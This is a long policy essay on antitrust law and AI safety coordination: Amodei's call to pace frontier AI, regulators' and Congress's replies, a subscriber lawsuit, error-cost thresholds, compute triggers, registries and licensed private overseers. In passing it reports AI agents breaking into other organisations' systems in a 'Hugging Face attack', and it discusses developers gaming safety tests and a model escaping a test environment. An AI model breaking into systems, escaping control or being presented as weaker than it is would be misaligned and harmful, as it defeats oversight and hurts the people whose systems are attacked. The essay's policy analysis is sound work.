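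On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its next generation, and that the Hugging Face attack was a warning to the whole industry. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to its own employees' access, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and asked the government for a "narrow waiver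 for certain kinds of safety conversations". He did not think officials needed to join those conversations.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. The whole exchange took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

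### The reply from Washington

Three days later the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulation would create barriers to entry that protect the companies already in the market. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. That Thursday another senior US official was less critical, saying enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

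Congress was divided over an antitrust exemption for AI. Senators tried to add one to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed, mostly through the public statements of September 12, to slow down, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

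By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption, which Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes as broad. A moat is business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver in September, so the two sides may have been arguing about different requests.

The administration's two criticisms are hard to reconcile. President Trump had asked in September why industry leaders would want regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that bankrupt the leading companies would not protect them from competition, though moderate rules might if they cost small companies proportionally more than large ones.

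### Why an agreement to slow down is suspect

An agreement to make less works much like an agreement to charge more. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake a fifth fewer loaves, customers will bid up the price even if the bakers never discussed prices. Courts therefore usually condemn both kinds of agreement per se, without considering the reasons for them.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a court could see a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because rivals would be promising each other to hold back new products. To make a pause work, companies would need commitments, mutual checks and penalties, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

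The labs could ask for the more lenient rule of reason. The Supreme Court used it in 1984 to judge limits on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some restrictions, but the Court still ruled against the limits. AI developers can sell a chatbot without each other's agreement, so this reasoning does not help them much.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a greater obstacle. The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics barred them from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work and make buildings dangerous. Without deciding whether this was true, the Supreme Court held that the rule of reason covers only a practice's effect on competition, so a defendant cannot argue that competition is itself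 harmful. The Court wrote that an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

On this reading, a lab might prove that racing was likely to cause a catastrophe and find the proof legally irrelevant, because the rule of reason counts only harm to competition. The lab could argue that safety is part of product quality, since customers want reliable models, but that argument suits faults that hurt customers better than disasters that mostly hurt other people. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risk, but doubts that many companies would want to spend years in court and risk triple damages to find out.

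Courts have good reasons to distrust safety arguments from competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and won by four votes. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the manufacturers in 1988. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies settled without admitting it. That programme is an uncomfortable precedent for AI developers because it began as research cooperation for the public's benefit.

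### What the labs can already do together

Most safety cooperation carries much less antitrust risk than a pause. If labs test each other's models or share research on how to control them, a court would normally apply the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation of this kind in 2025. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), they used only models they had already released, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

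The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. In 2015 Congress exempted the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. For anything else, companies used to consult the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, so he can be suspicious of an exemption and still support clearer guidance. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry on the subject.

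The hardest cases fall between joint research and a formal pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and tell the others, who would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead's analysis suggests that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

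| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One lab slows down by its own decision | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Labs test each other's models or share safety research | Moderate to low; rule of reason |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test can stop another lab's work |
| Labs agree directly to pause | High; a court may not consider the reasons |
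| Congress orders developers to pause | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate about a waiver suggests. Miller points to several existing options that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. One is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would currently object to a specific plan.

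### What the subscribers have to prove

The subscribers' main difficulty may be proving an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that point to an actual agreement, because companies may behave alike without one. Leaders of all four companies said similar things on one day, but if each decided separately that slowing down was wise, they broke no law. OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they slowed some training for safety reasons, and a judge would want to know whether either did so in exchange for the other's promise.

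Public statements can still lead to antitrust charges. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, one of two publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, of using remarks to stock analysts to invite its rival to end a price war. Valassis settled. The FTC did not have to prove that the rival had accepted, but private plaintiffs cannot sue under the statute the FTC used.

The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. They would have little legal basis to object, since the Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors may lobby together even for laws that would harm their rivals.

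If the subscribers prove an agreement and the court condemns it per se, they don't have to show that it was unreasonable, but they still have to show that it injured them, for example by slowing improvements to their subscriptions. That means estimating how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the agreement, which is as speculative as the forecasts in monopoly cases.

### Does rivalry make AI companies more careful?

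The labs' case depends on the claim that none of them can afford to slow down alone. Suppose two labs each earn $10 billion if they work at the same speed. If only one slows down, it earns $4 billion and its rival earns $16 billion. An accident would cost each of them $200 billion, and the probability of one is 2% if both race, 1.5% if one slows down and 1% if both do.

After subtracting the expected cost of an accident, each lab makes $6 billion if both race and $8 billion if both slow down. But if one lab slows down alone, it makes $1 billion while its rival makes $13 billion. Racing pays better whatever the other lab does, so both race and make $6 billion each instead of $8 billion.

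The bakers are in the same position. Each does better if all of them bake less, but a baker who cuts back alone loses customers. The labs may be right that none can slow down alone, but members of a cartel could truthfully say the same. The bakers, however, gain at their customers' expense, while the labs in the example gain only because accidents become less likely. In practice, a slowdown might also save the labs billions of dollars in computing power, and an outsider could not easily tell which gain motivated them.

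Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of a similar race in 2013 and found that adding competitors can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. Knowing how capable the other teams are can also increase the danger. But their model assumes that the first team to succeed wins everything. If a rival can catch up in a few months, as Goldstein and Salib argue, winning is worth less and there is less reason to neglect safety. Recursive self-improvement might make a small lead permanent, and then the model would fit much better. The racing argument is therefore strongest for future capabilities that critics such as the Internet Governance Project doubt.

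The direct evidence that competition makes labs careless is suggestive but limited. When Jan Leike resigned as head of OpenAI's alignment work in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another researcher who left the company warned that even a lab that wanted to develop AI responsibly could face rivals who cut corners. These are informed opinions about one company, and neither measures how much of the problem came from competition.

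Felstead also cites the 2023 open letter that asked all labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Competitive pressure could explain this, or the labs may have seen little reason to stop. Amodei now argues that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers.

Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's competition chief, argues that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360. She addressed the subject at Fordham University's antitrust conference in New York on September 17, two days after Ferguson's remarks. In the excerpt on the European Commission's *Newsroom* page, she called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence" in keeping markets open. She also said that digital markets need rules in advance because traditional enforcement had sometimes come too late.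 One of her priorities is to stop large technology companies from using their existing dominance to gain control of AI. Ribera sees competition and regulation as working together, whereas Ferguson had warned that regulation could protect the leading companies from competition.

Amodei himself believes that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practices. This mechanism is plausible, but the only evidence for it is a chief executive's account that reflects well on his own company. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition can weaken safety.

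Competition rewards what customers and recruits can see. A business will soon stop paying for a model that deletes its files, but it cannot see whether a model has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of escaping its developer's control. Most victims of an escape would also not be customers. Competition is therefore likely to improve reliability more than protection against rare disasters.

The Hugging Face attack supports a different argument for having several independent organisations. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Anthropic searched its own records that month and found that its models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Independence and disclosure helped in both cases, and neither required the companies to compete for customers. A slowdown agreement that left companies free to investigate and publish would preserve much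 of that benefit.

### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Dave Karpf, who writes critically about technology executives, agrees that the race is dangerous but does not trust the company leading it to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public. A pause could lock in the companies' ranking at a moment that suits Anthropic.

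A private agreement among four American companies would nevertheless do little to shield them from competition. A cartel profits only if outsiders cannot supply what its members hold back. Meta and the Chinese developers would be free to continue, and they would gain ground on the companies in the agreement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already dismissed his competitors' warnings as "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

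A legal limit on everyone would change that. Amodei wants governments to require other leading companies to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, and in November he proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Ferguson warned about exempting the leading companies from antitrust law while imposing costly rules on their challengers. Lawmakers could weaken that objection by applying the limits only to developers with the most capable models or the largest research budgets, though this would still restrict any entrant that was about to catch up.

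### Guidance, supervised talks or a statute

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for businesses, asked antitrust experts about safety agreements between AI companies. Its report *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One expert cited *Professional Engineers* and worried that if courts accepted safety as a reason for limiting competition, companies would soon invoke other social goals. Another called for prompt business review letters, noting that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A third also recommended letters but lacked confidence in today's agencies.

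Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing, but it would do less for a pause because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A favourable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

Felstead proposes amending the cooperative research act to allow limits on output if they demonstrably reduce a specific danger, are temporary, and are open to outside review. The amendment would also protect companies from private suits, but someone would still have to decide whether the danger was real, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

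Supervision could reduce that problem. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request "a ruse", but they also offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington has leaders they consider capable of dealing with the problem. Their position shows that opponents of an exemption need not oppose all cooperation.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers one model for such talks. It lets the US government sponsor agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives the participants a legal defence against antitrust suits. Federal officials chair the meetings where companies draw up an agreement, and the government keeps a full transcript. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Amodei's proposal did not require officials to attend, so companies could discuss prices or release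 dates under cover of safety without outsiders knowing. Official supervision would make that harder, although it would help less if the officials wanted the talks to favour particular companies.

A statute requiring developers to stop at defined levels of danger would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law and would not need to make promises to each other. It would also weaken Karpf's objection, because the leading company would no longer set the pace. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, but in June he thought it was the least likely in the near term. Trump has since rejected the calls for regulation, and the White House accord is voluntary.

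## Setting the burden of proof: error costs and mixed rules

Any oversight rule will sometimes stop something harmless (a false positive) and sometimes allow something harmful (a false negative). Error-cost analysis compares the expected losses from the two kinds of mistake to decide how much evidence officials need before they act. Antitrust scholars have argued about this comparison for more than forty years, and only some of their reasoning applies to AI.

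### Easterbrook's case for leniency

Richard Posner and others analysed legal rules this way in the 1970s, but Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago and soon to be a federal judge, did most to make the method influential in antitrust. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), he argued that judges know too little about business to tell most good practices from bad ones. He thought that even twelve economists with all the data on a practice and unlimited computing power would disagree about whether it helped consumers. Since judges cannot avoid mistakes, he wanted rules that favoured the less costly kind, which he thought was allowing harmful conduct.

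His main reason was that mistaken condemnations last longer than mistaken approvals. "Monopoly is self-destructive," Easterbrook wrote. If a court wrongly allows one, the monopoly's high prices attract competitors, who eventually bring prices down. If the Supreme Court wrongly condemns a useful practice, every company has to avoid it until the Court changes its mind.

He also thought that wrongly condemning a practice often does more damage, while the error lasts, than wrongly allowing one. As in Oliver Williamson's merger example, a practice that lowers costs saves money on every unit sold, but a monopoly price wastes value only on the purchases that customers give up.

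Most practices that reach court are also harmless, so even fairly accurate judges would condemn more harmless practices than harmful ones. Easterbrook supposed that 5% of tying arrangements are harmful and that courts err 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such arrangements, courts would condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones.

Easterbrook still supported the per se ban on price fixing between rivals. For other practices, he proposed a series of filters that would end weak cases early. For example, a plaintiff would have to show that the company had market power, and judges would be suspicious of lawsuits by competitors.

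### How long monopolies and precedents last

Jonathan Baker's reply, *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015), accepts the method but argues that conservative scholars apply it with mistaken assumptions, including that monopoly soon corrects itself. General Motors, Kodak and IBM eventually lost their dominance, but only after decades. Baker also cites a study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted more than eight years on average, and enforcement ended 80% of them, so many would probably have lasted longer without it.

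Bad precedents can be short-lived too. The Supreme Court took seven years to abandon a 1933 decision that let coal producers sell through a joint agency, and ten years to drop a ban on dealer restrictions, in the Sylvania case. Judges can also limit a precedent without overruling it. The Supreme Court has never revisited its strict merger decisions of the 1960s, but lower courts stopped following them closely.

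Baker's evidence weakens Easterbrook's argument but doesn't reverse it. The cartel study shows that high prices don't reliably attract competitors, but Easterbrook wanted to keep cartels banned. Two overruled precedents are also a very small sample. The Court took 96 years to abandon its ban on manufacturers setting minimum retail prices, although it softened the rule within a decade, and scholars still disagree about whether the ban was a mistake.

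A 2020 article in *Regulation*, the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine, calls Easterbrook's prescription fundamentally sound but proposes adjusting his view of the relative harms of too much and too little enforcement. Gavil and Salop, in *Probability, Presumptions and Evidentiary Burdens in Antitrust Analysis*, go further, arguing that mistaken assumptions have made courts too likely to miss harmful conduct by dominant firms. It seems best to estimate the relative harms of over- and under-enforcement separately for each kind of conduct.

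### When to act on uncertain evidence

Let *p* be the probability that an AI system or a business practice is harmful, *W* the cost of wrongly acting against a harmless one, and *M* the cost of missing a harmful one. Acting is a mistake only if the system is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the system is harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Officials should act when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as:

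*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil case. If acting wrongly is four times as bad as missing a real harm, as someone with Easterbrook's views might assume, the threshold is 80%. If missing a real harm is ten times as bad as acting wrongly, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

Officials seldom know *p*. They usually have a rough starting estimate and a test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose 5% of AI systems are dangerous, and 80% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the harmless ones fail a safety test. Out of 1,000 systems, 40 dangerous and 190 harmless ones fail. A system that fails therefore has a 17% chance of being dangerous (40 out of 230). That is above the 9% threshold, so officials should act, although more than four in five of the systems they stop will be harmless.

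Now suppose developers learn to game the test, for instance by training their models on its questions, so that only 30% of dangerous systems fail. A system that fails then has only a 7% chance of being dangerous (15 out of 205), so officials should leave it alone.

| Per 1,000 systems, 50 of them dangerous | Reliable test | Gamed test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that fail | 40 | 15 |
| Harmless systems that fail | 190 | 190 |
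| Chance that a failing system is dangerous | 17% | 7% |
| Cost of stopping every system that fails | 290 | 540 |
| Cost of ignoring the test | 500 | 500 |

The table counts a loss of one for each harmless system wrongly stopped and ten for each dangerous system missed. Officials who keep acting on the gamed test do worse than officials who ignore it. With a false alarm rate of 20%, officials should act on a failure only if the test catches more than 38% of dangerous systems. Developers of dangerous systems can therefore defeat the test without all passing it, as long as they make it so unreliable that a failure is only weak evidence of danger.

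This assumes that gaming gives officials no other information. If developers with something to hide are more likely to game a test, evidence of gaming should raise the estimated probability of danger.

### Who has to produce the evidence

The same reasoning helps explain presumptions. *The Evolution and Vitality of Merger Presumptions* (Salop 2015) uses decision theory and Bayes' law (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence) to connect a presumption with the burden of rebutting it. The right burden depends on how likely harm was initially and how reliable the new evidence is.

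Suppose experience with one kind of AI system puts the starting probability of danger at 12%. That is above the 9% threshold, so officials should act unless the developer produces reassuring evidence. Passing the reliable test lowers the probability to about 3%, which rebuts the presumption. Passing the gamed test leaves it at almost 11%, so the presumption stands.

Gaming a test therefore helps a developer when officials have to prove danger, but hurts it when the developer has to prove safety, because it then needs a test that officials believe. Shifting the burden has this effect only if officials know that the test is unreliable. The judge who approved T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint let the companies rebut a presumption against the merger partly with expectations about Dish that proved wrong.

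Courts do not always combine evidence in this way, since most rule-of-reason plaintiffs lose before the defendant has to justify its conduct. *An Enquiry Meet for the Case* (Salop 2017) suggests that courts should not apply the steps in a rigid order. A weak justification can be evidence of harm, and a judge who stops at the first step will not consider that evidence.

### What the calculation leaves out

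The result depends heavily on *M*, which nobody can measure for a catastrophe. If missing the harm is a hundred times as bad as wrongly acting, the threshold falls to 1%, and officials in the example should stop every system without testing it. If missing the harm is infinitely bad, as some people argue about human extinction, any probability of harm above zero is enough to justify acting. Winter and Bullock, two legal scholars, reply in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that the benefits of advanced AI might be just as large, since it could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. With infinities on both sides, the formula gives no answer.

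The starting probability is also a guess. Antitrust agencies can study hundreds of completed mergers, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. A calculation with guessed inputs can show which disagreements affect the result, but it can't settle them.

The formula also assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, the threshold rises from 9% to about 17%, and a failure on the reliable test barely justifies action. Officials can often take steps short of stopping a system, such as ordering more tests or limiting who can use it.

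Rules also affect people who never go to court. Baker gives the example of a ban on parking by fire hydrants. With very harsh penalties nobody would park there, and with no enforcement nobody would get a ticket. Neither policy would produce wrongful convictions or wrongful acquittals, but either could be a bad rule. Counting mistakes in decided cases misses the useful conduct that a strict rule discourages and the harmful conduct that a lax rule permits.

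Total costs also don't show who pays them. Curl and Rozenshtein note that developers typically pass the cost of preventive rules on to customers. When the law responds only after harm occurs, victims who cannot afford a lawyer may never recover their losses, even if the total cost to society is small.

### Where AI differs from markets

Easterbrook's argument for leniency relies on high prices attracting competitors. No similar mechanism repairs the damage after someone uses a model to build a weapon. In such cases, the harm from a wrongful acquittal may last longer than the harm from any mistaken precedent.

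Wrongful restrictions can also cause permanent harm. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power blocked clean energy and probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Reversing the rules, though possible in principle, would not undo those deaths. A policymaker who treats only the harm from AI as permanent will therefore set the threshold for restrictions too low.

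AI can also cause harm faster than the legal process can respond. Enforcers had eight years to find the average cartel in the study Baker cites, and they could still fine its members afterwards. An attack on a power grid may be over before anyone has identified the model behind it. But the antitrust comparison works well for AI harms that are slow and repairable. If a lender's software overcharges customers, for example, a court can order refunds.

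Another difference is that the regulated technology keeps changing. Developers update their models almost weekly, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). If an evaluation takes six months and the developer releases a new version every month, the result describes a model six versions old. Rules written for current technology can go out of date almost as quickly. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping of music, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete, according to Winter and Bullock.

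State power is also a larger concern with AI than in merger control. Wrongly blocking a merger keeps two companies separate, but officials who gain control over the most capable AI systems might use them to entrench themselves or punish opponents. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock wrote that the US Department of War appeared to be misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in contract negotiations. But they acknowledged that a government might need those powers in a real emergency.

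The harm from acting wrongly depends on the power that officials use. An unnecessary report wastes some employees' time, while an unnecessary seizure of a company could damage a democracy. A single burden of proof for all AI oversight therefore makes little sense. Officials could reasonably require a report at a 1% chance of serious harm but need far stronger evidence to shut a developer down.

### Thresholds based on computing power and revenue

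The EU AI Act's presumption for general-purpose models works this way. If a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

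The presumption resembles the one in *Philadelphia National Bank*, except that a merging company that failed to rebut it lost its deal, while an AI developer that fails to do so can still sell its model. A mistaken presumption therefore does much less harm, so weaker evidence is enough to justify the rule. The lower standard matters because training computation is a poor measure of danger, since it doesn't reflect what a developer trained the model to do or who can use it.

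The threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If the computation needed for a given capability fell as fast as training costs, which halve about every eight months, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take only 10^25 after about 27 months, and dangerous models would begin to fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, as computation gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed the threshold, including those of smaller companies that may struggle to comply. Ball adds that thresholds based on initial training did not capture the first reasoning models, which developers improved through a further stage of training.

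A developer can try to game the threshold by stopping just short of it, or by letting a smaller model do more computation when it answers a question, since the threshold counts only training. The Commission can partly address this by designating a model below the threshold as risky or by changing the threshold, which doesn't require new legislation.

Modified models are harder to classify. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. A skilled company could change a model substantially with less.

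California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product would escape them, much as purchases of young drug companies escape premerger notification. Developers cannot rebut either threshold with evidence that their model is harmless.

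Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count and update the definition regularly. This would keep the rule current but give companies more chances to lobby for a favourable definition. Winter and Bullock accept that agencies are less accountable than legislatures and want elected officials to supervise the agencies closely. Ball prefers to regulate companies because they change less often than their models. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed doing this with a spending trigger. The trigger would also cover a laboratory with no revenue, though its managers could move research to partners or classify it as something else.

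### Duties to produce evidence before harm

In the worked example, officials with the gamed test can do no better than ignore it, at a cost of 500 per 1,000 systems. The reliable test lowers that cost to 290. Improving the test is therefore worth up to 210 per 1,000 systems, or about a fifth of the cost of one wrongful stop per system tested. An information duty that costs less than that is worthwhile even if nobody has yet been hurt.

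*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national registry for the most advanced models. The closest antitrust precedent is premerger notification. Before offering such a model in a country, a developer would confidentially tell the government how much computation and what data it used, what tests it ran, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The developer would not have to pass any test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work.

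The Biden administration proposed a simpler version, a rule requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes but did not object to the idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

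Companies can comply with such duties and still reveal little. A developer chooses which tests to run, so it can avoid learning about dangers it would have to report. Hadfield's registry would also cover only models offered in the country, so a developer would not have to register an internal model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

Whistleblowers can provide evidence that the company does not control. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks, so an engineer who discovered a danger by accident might not qualify. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would protect anyone who reports a substantial and specific danger to a government agency, even if no one has broken the law.

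Besides giving officials information, Hadfield's registry would let them suspend a model's registration, and customers would then have to stop using the model. Officials could respond quickly to a real danger, but a mistaken suspension could shut down thousands of businesses, and a government could threaten suspension to punish a company. Suspending a model should therefore require much stronger evidence than registering it, and companies should be able to appeal quickly.

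### Powers prepared in advance

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid strict regulation for now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate well later. They would gather information, hire experts, evaluate models and help developers protect their models from theft. Winter and Bullock also suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs. Their argument depends on a real chance that AI will be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and on the claim that building a competent agency takes years.

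Under this strategy, officials follow part of Easterbrook's advice by not condemning what they do not understand, but they do not rely on the market to correct mistakes while they learn. Judge Mehta took a similar approach to Google's default payments when he promised to reconsider a ban.

An if-then rule might let officials delay the release of any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. If companies supplied the evidence, they could avoid the trigger by testing a model with poor tools or too little time, which would make it look weaker. Government evaluators with their own access to the model would make this harder. Officials could also misuse a vague trigger by declaring that a disfavoured company had met it.

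Expiry dates, which Winter and Bullock do not propose, would address two of their worries: that regulation is hard to remove and that governments may abuse emergency powers. An order delaying a release, for instance, could lapse after 60 days unless a court extended it. The government would then have to produce evidence promptly, and a mistaken order would delay the developer by two months. Developers could stall until the order expired, so the 60-day period should pause while they withhold records. Agencies might also renew their powers routinely, as legislatures often do with temporary laws.

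Many proposals for AI governance would expand emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, because a catastrophe might require the president to act fast. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave this out because a government could use the power against its own citizens or critics. They prefer measures that help a government protect people without giving it much more power over them, such as better safety evaluations. They also want officials to use only AI systems designed to refuse illegal orders. Their strategy is therefore weakest in a sudden emergency, when the government would have good information but might lack the legal power to act on it.

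### Competing private overseers

Hadfield and Ball both propose that governments license private organisations to do most of the oversight. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and the private overseers would work out what companies must do to achieve them. Each company would have to hire a licensed overseer but could choose which one.

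In Ball's version, joining is voluntary. A certified developer would be audited every year and protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that America already gives phone and electricity companies similar protection, since nobody can sue a phone company over a fraudster's call.

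Both proposals extend antitrust's reliance on competition to the overseers. Hadfield compares her model with FINRA, a private body that regulates American securities brokers under government supervision, but she wants several such bodies to compete, to encourage investment in better methods. Companies could easily switch between them, which economists call contestability. Ball's proposed protection from lawsuits also resembles the limit on antitrust damages for joint research.

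Developers could game such a system by choosing the most lenient overseer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and those agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. To discourage developers from doing the same, Ball proposes letting the government revoke a negligent overseer's licence, which would remove legal protection from all of its clients. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid overseers known to be lax.

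This threat may be hard to carry out. If three overseers served the five to ten leading American developers, revoking one licence would affect about a third of them, including some that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the mechanism blunt and thinks officials would therefore reserve it for serious misconduct, but they might never use it.

Hadfield's overseers would have to show that their methods achieve the outcomes the government sets. Officials can check this for car accidents, which happen often enough to count. For biological weapons, her example of an outcome is that a model should not raise the risk above what existing tools already create. This is the marginal-risk test again, and a small increase would be nearly impossible to measure. An overseer could keep its licence for years with a useless method, because the disaster it was supposed to prevent is rare.

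Both proposals also need a capable government office to supervise the overseers, as Winter and Bullock point out. Another problem with Ball's version is that developers can stay out. A company that uses its best models mainly for its own research has few customers who could misuse them, so it would gain little from legal protection. The protection would not cover harm that a model causes on its own. Ball thinks a developer could and probably should be liable if its model escaped a test environment and defrauded people.
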